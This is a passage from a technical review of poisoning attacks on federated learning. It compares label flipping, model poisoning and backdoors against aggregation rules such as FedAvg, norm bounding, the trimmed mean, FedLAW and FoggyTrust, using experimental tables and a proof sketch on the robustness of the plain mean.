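Every client had the same weight in these tests, so a large dataset helped a poisoned client only indirectly. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that training on more mislabelled data produced a longer local update and a model with a higher loss on clean data. They therefore gave each poisoned client a very large dataset. On FEMNIST, this was 20,000 samples, compared with about 20 for each honest client.

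This is probably due to the number of local steps. Each FEMNIST client made five passes over its data in batches of ten, so clients with more samples took proportionally more steps. The last column below shows the result if the server used FedAvg's weights instead, in a round with one poisoned client and 49 honest clients of average size.

| Size of poisoned dataset | Samples | Local steps | Weight share, equal weights | Weight share, FedAvg |
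|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 times | 200 | 100 | 2% | 17% |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 67% |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 95% |
| 10,000 times | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2% | 99.5% |

The measured losses of 2 to 5 points come from a server that ignored sample counts, which limits what they show about FedAvg. Under FedAvg, a client with 20,000 false samples would almost completely control any round it joined, without lying about its count. The 34 poisoned clients would together have about as many samples as all the honest clients. Rounds without poisoned clients would still help the model recover.

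Shejwalkar and colleagues tested all five dataset sizes in the table, and the damage generally rose only slightly with size. With up to 1% of clients poisoned, they call the damage negligible on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the poisoned datasets are 1,000 times the average size. This is hard to reconcile with the losses above, which came from datasets of about that size. Elsewhere they describe the effect on plain averaging as non-trivial and dependent on the dataset. The evidence is firmer for robust rules, where data poisoning had a negligible effect at realistic dataset sizes and numbers of clients.

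### Limits on datasets and updates

A phone has only a short time to train in each round, so the researchers consider a local dataset more than 100 times the average size unrealistic. They recommend that operators also limit how much data each client may use.

Such a limit is well suited to countering data poisoning, because the attacker has changed the data but not the software. The app can train on a random selection of, say, 200 samples. It would then take 100 steps instead of 1,000, and under FedAvg it would accurately report 200 samples and get 17% of the weight in the example above instead of 67%. Portnoy and colleagues' cap reduces only the weight, not the number of steps. Neither measure stops a client with altered software from sending a harmful update, and a limit inside the app does not prevent false sample counts.

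In norm bounding, the server sets a maximum length $\tau$ for client updates and shortens any longer update to that length without changing its direction. If $\tau$ is 2 and a client sends an update of length 10, the server multiplies it by 0.2. With 50 equally weighted clients, no single client can move the global model by more than $\tau/50$ per round. Gboard's cap on each user's contribution is the same kind of limit.

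With up to 1% of clients poisoned, norm bounding kept the accuracy loss below 1 point on all three datasets, about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did. On CIFAR-10, it did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. It also takes little computation, because the server measures each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair. But with 10% of clients poisoned, the shortened updates still pointed far enough in the wrong direction to do real damage. In a 5,000-round test with model poisoning by 0.1% of clients, accuracy fell by almost 5 points under norm bounding but was unaffected under the other two rules.

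With FedAvg's weights, norm bounding would also need a cap on clients' example counts, because under a norm bound of $\tau$, a client with 67% of the weight could still move the model by $0.67\tau$, compared with $0.02\tau$ under equal weights.

### The size of honest datasets

Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the average size of the honest datasets by dividing the same data among more or fewer clients. On CIFAR-10, for example, clients held an average of 50 images in a federation of 1,000 and 10 in a federation of 5,000. With 1% of clients poisoned, the researchers saw no clear overall effect of dataset size on the damage.

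The effect of honest clients' dataset size varied across experiments. On CIFAR-10 with norm bounding, attacks did less harm when honest clients had more data, which the researchers attribute to better honest updates. On FEMNIST with robust rules, dataset size made no difference, perhaps because the task is easy. Model poisoning against plain averaging on CIFAR-10 did more harm as honest datasets grew.

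For data poisoning, the test always made the poisoned datasets 100 times the size of the average honest one, so they grew along with the honest datasets. It therefore could not have detected any benefit from larger honest datasets outnumbering a fixed amount of poison.

The researchers nevertheless suggest a minimum dataset size for clients, because their federations with moderately large datasets resisted nearly all the attacks. This advice goes beyond a finding of no clear effect, but it agrees with Yin and colleagues' proof that small datasets limit what robust rules can guarantee. Larger local datasets also raised accuracy in general. However, a minimum excludes people with less data. Even a minimum of ten images would have removed most clients from Yi and colleagues' long-tailed federation, where most clients probably held one or two.

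### Spam filters and malware detectors

Outside image benchmarks, Bi, Li and colleagues (*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, 2024) trained a filter for spam text messages and a detector for Android malware. They used FedAvg's weights and gave clients unequal amounts of data. In the main test, about 47,000 messages or 7,700 apps were split among 200 clients, and the server picked 20 clients per round. With the distribution they used, the largest client typically holds about six times the average.

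Poisoned clients flipped every label they had, so spam became non-spam and the reverse. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Poisoned clients | Spam filter | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 3.25 |
| 40% | 98.58 | 8.01 |

The last figure for spam equals the filter's entire accuracy without an attack, which would mean that the attacked filter got every message wrong. Most clients were honest, and random guessing would get half the messages right, so a failed run recorded as zero seems more likely.

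Bi and colleagues treat poisoning of up to 5% of clients as realistic, which is 50 times the limit in the phone study. At that level, only about a third of rounds contain no poisoned client, so the model withstands the poisoning mainly because honest clients outweigh the false labels in the same round. Given the distribution of dataset sizes, poisoned clients almost never hold more than half of a round's weight when they make up 5% of clients. At 30%, they do in about 8% of rounds, which may help explain why the spam filter failed well before half of all labels were false.

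In a further test, 40% of clients were poisoned but flipped only part of their labels. Together, the two tests separate the effects of the number of poisoned clients and the amount of poison. The shares in the first column are approximate because client sizes vary, and the other columns give accuracy losses in points.

| Share of all labels flipped | Spam, all labels at fewer clients | Spam, some labels at 40% of clients | Malware, all labels at fewer clients | Malware, some labels at 40% of clients |
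|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 45.79 | 3.25 | 1.54 |

For spam, the total share of false labels seems to matter more than how many clients hold them. The two columns differ by less than the spread Bi and colleagues report, which reaches 14.5 points at 20%. Zhao and colleagues' backdoors, by contrast, depended heavily on how widely the poison was distributed.

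Bi and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks because they consider these harder to carry out and more harmful to real applications than targeted attacks. But a spammer wants a particular campaign to get through and has little use for a filter that fails at random. If that campaign makes up 0.1% of messages, the filter could miss all of it and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, less than the 0.14 points that they call negligible.

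In tests without an attack, malware detection was slightly better when client sizes were more uneven, with a precision of 97.97% compared with 95.38% in the most even split. A tight cap on large clients' dataset sizes might lose some of that benefit.

### Organisations instead of phones

Both studies also simulated federations of organisations, with similar results. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations collecting data from many users, some of whom supplied false data. The false data had no effect on plain averaging, whether the poisoned users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. In Bi and colleagues' federation of 20 organisations, one fully poisoned organisation caused a drop of at most 0.06 points.

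These tests say little about poisoned organisations that hold much of the data, like the two largest hospitals in Tertulino and colleagues' simulation.

### Later work on realistic attacks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the argument about realism to backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They pointed out how much random selection hinders attackers who need to act together. If the server picks ten of 100 clients in a round, an attacker must control about 71 clients to be 99% certain that at least four of the ten are malicious.

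Their federation had that size and used FedAvg's weights, with 1% to 10% of clients malicious. They ran backdoor attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables, and averaged the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds so that one lucky round could not decide the result. When the clients had similar data and equally reliable devices, several attacks succeeded almost every time. When data, devices and connections varied, the results became erratic:

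- On image and text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.
- On hospital discharge records, the edge-case attack worked consistently, but three others did much worse.
- On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a single share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which would have exposed it.

Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. They attribute the lower risk partly to the small number of attackers and their irregular participation. However, their two settings differ in how varied the clients are, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of that variety. They omit their results for indiscriminate attacks as incomplete, so the paper doesn't show which strategy is weakened more.

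These results matter because plain averaging is still common. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no built-in defence against poisoning.

### What averaging dilutes

A common explanation for weak results is that averaging dilutes the poison. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review by Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), repeats this explanation but relies on a much older paper by Bhagoji and colleagues, so the review adds no new evidence.

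Dilution follows from the influence formula, but it protects overall accuracy better than it protects a single class. *Poison to Detect* (2025) studies honest clients that flip labels in their own rarest class to detect targeted overfitting. With ten classes, the rarest makes up at most 10% of a client's data, so each client corrupts at most 10% of its data, and the weighted average across clients can't exceed 10% either, whatever their sizes. The paper attributes most of the accuracy loss to the false labels when clients have similar data, and to client drift when their data differ greatly.

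If every client has the same rarest class and flips all of its labels, that class has no correct labels left. The corrupted share of all clients' data is still no more than 10%, because the data from the other nine classes are honest.

The pooled-loss argument shows roughly how many more false labels an indiscriminate attacker needs. With ten equal classes and one fixed false label for each, outnumbering the correct labels in one class takes about 5% of all labels, while doing so in every class takes 50%. Random false labels are even less efficient. If a share $q$ of the labels in each class is false and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong label has a share of $q/9$, so the correct label stays ahead until $q$ exceeds 90%. Real models can fail much earlier, as the spam filter did, but the attacker still has to overcome the correct labels in every class.

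### The strategies side by side

Few experiments compare indiscriminate and targeted poisoning on the same clients. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly explain this by noting that researchers mostly use model poisoning for indiscriminate attacks and data poisoning for targeted ones. Their own label-flipping test is targeted. *FedNIA* (2025) runs both indiscriminate and targeted data poisoning in one federation of 100 clients, but to test a defence rather than to compare the attacks. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran label flipping and a backdoor on the same ten clients, but both attacks were targeted.

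The table therefore combines results from different federations. It can show what each strategy depends on, but its numbers are not a fair comparison of the strategies.

| | Indiscriminate label flipping | Targeted label flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the poison must outweigh | Correct labels in every class | Correct labels on similar inputs | No correctly labelled inputs with the trigger, only similar inputs without it |
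| Clients needed | Almost no loss at 5% and a large loss at 20% to 30% in the spam test | About 10% for a modest loss in a common class, and far fewer if few clients hold the class | 0.5% to 1% for rare inputs, although many tests used 10% |
| Samples needed | About 20% of all labels for a clear loss in the spam test | Often around half of the similar samples, which can be under 1% of all data | A few hundred in central training of language models |
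| Role of weight share | Largely decides the outcome | Matters through the class share | Predicted success well in the sketch federation |
| Role of class share | Must be high in many classes at once | Largely decides the outcome | 100% from the first triggered sample |
| Effect on overall accuracy | Falls by design, but a few points may go unnoticed | Usually falls by no more than the class's share of the test data | Fell by less than 1 point in the sketch federation |
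| After the attackers leave | Probably recovers quickly, since honest clients hold correct labels for every class | Recovered soon in most runs | Stayed above 50% success for 48 to 263 rounds in tests with a pixel pattern |

The same few phones can therefore be harmless in an indiscriminate attack but dangerous in a targeted one. In the FEMNIST federation, 34 poisoned phones with ordinary datasets would hold about 680 of 680,000 samples. Those false labels would hardly matter if spread over all 62 classes, but if concentrated on a rare kind of input with 500 honest samples, they would outnumber the honest ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly say that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even against strong defences, but that as an indiscriminate attack it has no effect on an undefended federation at realistic scale.

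The reassuring results for indiscriminate poisoning should not be extended to targeted attacks on phones, because it is less certain how well targeted data poisoning works when an attacker controls only 0.1% of clients. Wang and colleagues' edge-case tests used at least 0.5%. CollaPois was tested with as few as 0.1%, but it requires control of the phones' software.

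## When plain averaging withstands false labels better than robust rules

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false labels do little harm to a plain average when an attacker controls 0.1% of the phones. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, reached a related conclusion for much larger shares of attackers. They proved that if an attacker can change only labels, and the honest clients' data differ enough, no aggregation rule can guarantee an error of a smaller order than the plain mean's. Several robust rules have worse guarantees. The full version, published by Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, extends an earlier proof from full gradients to gradients computed on random samples.

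False labels on genuine inputs can change a client's update, and therefore the mean, only by a limited amount. A rule that discards outliers also discards honest clients with unusual data, even when nobody attacks.

### Four clinics, two specialist centres and one poisoned client

Suppose seven clients each hold the same number of patient records, and the model is a single number, the predicted share of patients who have a disease. Each client sends the share of its records that carry a positive label. Four honest general clinics send 10% and two honest specialist centres send 90%, so the correct answer is their mean, 36.7%. The seventh client is poisoned. By changing its labels, it can send any share from 0% to 100%, but nothing outside that range.

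| Poisoned client sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (drops one value at each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.4% | 10% | 26.0% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 10% | 42.0% |
| 10,000%, by altering its update | 1,460% | 10% | 42.0% |

With false labels alone, the poisoned client can push the mean at most 9.0 points from the correct answer. The median is always off by 26.7 points because it ignores the specialist centres, and it would be equally wrong without the seventh client. The trimmed mean does better than the mean in the second row and worse in the first, and its largest error under false labels is 10.7 points.

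A more even split would make the median worse. With three honest clinics and three honest centres, the correct answer would be 50%. The poisoned client could move the median to either 10% or 90%, but it could shift the mean by only about 7 points.

The median is more accurate than the mean when the honest clients send similar values. If all six sent between 28% and 32%, with a mean of 30%, a poisoned client that sent 100% would raise the mean to 40% but leave the median at about 30%.

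### Two distances and the error bounds

Peng and colleagues describe a federation with three quantities:

- $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are poisoned.
- $\xi$ measures heterogeneity. It is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient.
- $A$ measures the strength of the poisoning. It is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the mean honest gradient.

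In the clinic example, $\xi$ is 53.3 points and $A$ is 63.3. The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth and bounded below, and that the random noise in each client's gradient is limited.

False labels have a limited effect on the gradient in softmax regression, a single-layer classifier. Let $z$ be the vector of one image's pixel values. The gradient for class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,z$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Changing the label from 7 to 1 adds $z$ to the gradient for class 7 and subtracts $z$ from the gradient for class 1. The total change has length $\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|$, regardless of the model's parameters or which false label the attacker picks. Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is finite for this classifier, but rely on measurements for neural networks.

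The bound for the mean then follows from the influence formula. With equal weights, the poisoned clients have a fraction $\delta$ of the total weight, so they move the average gradient by at most $\delta A$.

The proof uses a number $\rho$ to measure how good a robust rule is. The rule's output must lie within $\rho\,\xi$ of the mean honest gradient. Since no rule can identify the poisoned clients with certainty, $\rho$ can't be lower than the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1, and no rule meets the definition once half the clients are poisoned.

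An aggregate that is off by a fixed amount in every round keeps training from settling exactly at a minimum of the honest loss. Peng and colleagues measure the error that remains by the average squared length of the honest gradient, which would be zero at a minimum. After long training it is at most of the order of

$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule},$$

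with the same constant in front of both. The mean therefore has the better guarantee whenever $A/\xi$ is below $\rho/\delta$. The last column below gives that threshold for the best robust rule that could exist.

| Poisoned clients ($\delta$) | Lowest possible $\rho$ | Mean has the better guarantee if $A/\xi$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 2.5 |
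| 40% | 1 | 2.5 |

Existing rules have higher values of $\rho$. For the trimmed mean, the proven value is $3\delta/(1-2\delta)$ times a factor that can be as large as the square root of the number of honest clients. With nine honest clients and one poisoned client, this gives up to 1.125, compared with 0.1 for the mean. These are upper limits, and a rule can do much better in practice.

### Why no rule can do much better

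The proof that the mean is order-optimal compares two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose nine hospitals send 0 and a tenth sends 1. In the first situation, the tenth hospital has flipped its labels, and the correct answer is 0. In the second, the tenth is honest and treats unusual patients, while one of the other nine is poisoned, so the correct answer is the mean of eight zeros and a one, or about 0.11.

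The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The median gives 0, which is correct in the first case and off by 0.11 in the second. The mean gives 0.1, which is off by 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Any answer is off by at least 0.055 in one of the two cases. In general, this argument gives a minimum error of the order of $\delta^2$ times the smaller of $A^2$ and $\xi^2$. If $A$ is at most of order $\xi$, the mean's bound matches that minimum up to a constant factor.

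This condition requires very dissimilar data. Peng and colleagues prove that the condition holds for softmax regression when each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client holds. But with ten classes and nine honest clients, their limits allow $A$ to be almost eight times $\xi$, well above the threshold of 1.25. The argument for the mean therefore also relies on their measurements, in which $\xi$ was close to $A$ when each client held one class. When clients have similar data, $\xi$ shrinks towards zero but $A$ does not, so the guarantee is better for robust rules.

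### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter in experiments where one client in ten carried out the $9-y$ label attack. Centred clipping limits how far any update can lie from a reference point. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average. LFighter, which was designed against label flipping, sorts the clients' gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

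The table gives the accuracy of a small network on MNIST, in per cent. Lower values of the Dirichlet parameter mean the data is split less evenly between clients. At 0.01, a single client usually holds nearly all the images of a given digit.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped at the poisoned client | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
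| 1 | All | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | None | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The rows with no flipped labels show how robust rules can hurt honest clients. With the most uneven data, the trimmed mean scored 14.5 points lower than the plain mean. FedRA excluded honest clients with unusual data, and so did Krum in the tests with photographs of planes.

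The paper's title overstates these results. Peng and colleagues tested six levels of data unevenness and five rates of label flipping, and the mean was the most accurate rule in 15 of the 30 combinations. When the poisoned client flipped all its labels, the mean was the most accurate only with the most uneven data. At an unevenness setting of 0.1, LFighter beat it by 11 points. Perhaps the poisoned client held most of the images of one digit at that setting, but the other clients still had enough of them to train a model without it.

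FABA sometimes did better against a stronger attack. At 0.1, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.3% when the share of flipped labels went from 60% to 80%. A client with mostly false labels is probably easier to tell from an honest client with unusual data, so FABA removes the poisoned client more often.

An operator has to choose a rule before knowing how uneven the data are or how many labels are false. The mean was the safest choice in these tests because its lowest accuracy in any combination was 83.1%, compared with 81.5% for centred clipping, 78.6% for LFighter, 74.4% for FABA and 72.6% for the trimmed mean.

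In a further test, each client held all the images of one class. The mean was the most accurate rule for softmax regression and the small network on MNIST, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It was still generally the most accurate with two or three poisoned clients in ten. But because no other client had images of the same class, a perfect defence that excluded one poisoned client would have produced a model that could recognise only nine of the ten classes. The theorem's error measure doesn't include this loss because it covers only the honest clients' data.

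### Networks without a server

Robust rules can do worse still when clients exchange models only with their neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that when clients have very dissimilar data, the mean's error depends on the poisoned share of the whole network. The error of the best robust rules they analysed depends instead on the largest poisoned share in any group made up of an honest client and its neighbours.

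In one of their networks, only one client in ten was poisoned, but it supplied a third of the models that some honest clients combined. Ignoring constants, the squared-error bound for those robust rules is then about 11 times the bound for the mean. When they trained an image classifier on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset over this network, the mean was the most accurate rule if the data were highly non-IID, but robust rules were more accurate if the data were IID.

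The weights in this "weighted mean" come from the network's connections. Peng and colleagues choose them so that every client counts equally in the network-wide average, regardless of how many samples it has.

### What the theorem leaves out

The original theorem also weights all clients equally. Peng and colleagues assume that every client holds the same number of samples, which makes FedAvg with honest counts the plain mean. The theorem therefore does not justify weighting clients by the counts they declare. With unequal weights, $\delta$ in the influence formula becomes the poisoned clients' share of the total weight. If one client in ten is poisoned and declares as many samples as the other nine combined, its share rises from 10% to 50%, and the bound on the squared error becomes 25 times as large.

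The theorem also assumes that every client sends one gradient, or a running average of gradients, in each round. FedAvg clients usually take many local steps, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found that more mislabelled data produced longer updates in that case. A low average error can still leave a high error on a rare class. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors either, because the honest clients' data contain no inputs with the trigger.

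Model poisoning removes the limit on $A$ altogether. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, which introduced FedLAW, tested both kinds of attack on 200 clients with CIFAR-100. These are the accuracies with highly non-IID data, in per cent:

| Attack | Malicious clients | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean | FedLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 10% | 31.1 | 25.2 | 30.1 | 32.1 |
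| Label flipping | 40% | 19.7 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| Inverse gradient (model poisoning) | 10% | 1.0 | 22.6 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Inverse gradient (model poisoning) | 40% | 1.0 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 18.4 |

FedAvg beat both the median and the trimmed mean under label flipping, but did no better than random guessing under model poisoning by 10% of clients. When clients' data were more similar and 40% of clients flipped labels, the median (28.5%) and the trimmed mean (28.0%) outperformed FedAvg (26.9%), as expected from the theorem.

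Rassou and Gonzalez found a similar contrast on Fashion-MNIST, where half of each client's images came from one class and 20% of clients were malicious. Under label flipping, FedAvg reached 89.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for Krum, 83.3% for the median and 76.7% for the trimmed mean. Under a model-poisoning attack designed to defeat Krum, FedAvg's accuracy fell to 10%.

An operator who can rule out tampered software therefore has a reason to keep the plain mean, but most operators can't rule it out.

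### FedLAW learns the weights

In FedLAW, released in November 2025, the server learns the weights along with the model. While it is adjusting the weights, each round requires two exchanges with the clients:

1. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The clients report their loss and gradient on the trial model.
3. The server gives each client $i$ the score

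$$h_i = w_i + \beta\,(\alpha\, g_i\cdot\bar g - f_i),$$

where $w_i$ is its current weight, $g_i$ its first gradient, $\bar g$ the weighted mean gradient at the trial model and $f_i$ its reported loss. The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the model and the weights change.

4. The server sets all but the $s$ highest-scoring clients' weights to zero. It adjusts the remaining weights so that they add up to one and none exceeds a cap $t$.
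5. It updates the model with the new weights.

A client thus gains weight if its gradient agrees with the others' and its loss is low. To choose $s$, the operator needs a rough estimate of how many clients are malicious. With 200 clients and 80 expected attackers, $s$ would be 120. A cap of 1/120 would then give the remaining clients equal weights, while a higher cap would let their weights differ.

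With 40% of clients flipping labels on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data, FedLAW, which learns client weights, reached 70.5% accuracy. The next best rule, Bulyan, which combines Krum's selection with a median-like step, reached 62.2%. On CIFAR-100, with the same share of clients flipping labels, FedLAW beat FedAvg by 10.6 points on moderately non-IID data but by only 1.8 points on highly non-IID data, which favours plain averaging.

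An honest client with unusual data may have both a high loss and a gradient unlike the other clients', so FedLAW can exclude it too. On MNIST with 40% of clients flipping labels, about 1% of the clients that FedLAW flagged as malicious were honest when the data were moderately non-IID, and about 8% when they were highly non-IID.

The server adjusted the weights only in the first 20 rounds, to save communication. The paper (ICLR 2026) suggests refreshing them periodically if attacks might begin later.

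### FoggyTrust computes trust within groups

FoggyTrust, which Rassou and Gonzalez proposed in June 2026, assigns weight in two stages. It first applies FLTrust within groups of similar clients, where each group has its own intermediate server (a "fog node"). The central server then combines the groups' updates without trust scores, using FedAvg or one of two methods designed for dissimilar clients, FedAdam and SCAFFOLD.

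These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies with 20 malicious clients among 100, in per cent. The last column gives the range across the three versions.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 53.8–55.0 |
| Model poisoning designed against Krum | 32.1 | 48.4–49.6 |
| Model poisoning designed against the trimmed mean | 32.6 | 46.7–52.3 |
| Label flipping | 52.8 | 50.0–51.7 |

FoggyTrust made large gains against model poisoning, but all three of its versions did slightly worse than FLTrust against label flipping. FoggyTrust had little room to improve there, since FLTrust had lost only half a point to label flipping. On MNIST, the two methods performed almost equally under label flipping.

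Rassou and Gonzalez point out that gradients from false labels look plausible and agree with one another, and that a group of ten clients leaves less room for error than a federation of 100. If the 20 malicious clients were spread at random over ten groups, the chance that they made up at least half of some group would be about one in four. That group's update would still enter the second stage unchecked.

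The CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out plain FedAvg, which had beaten every other rule under label flipping on Fashion-MNIST. It therefore can't show whether either method of computing trust withstands false labels better than plain averaging.
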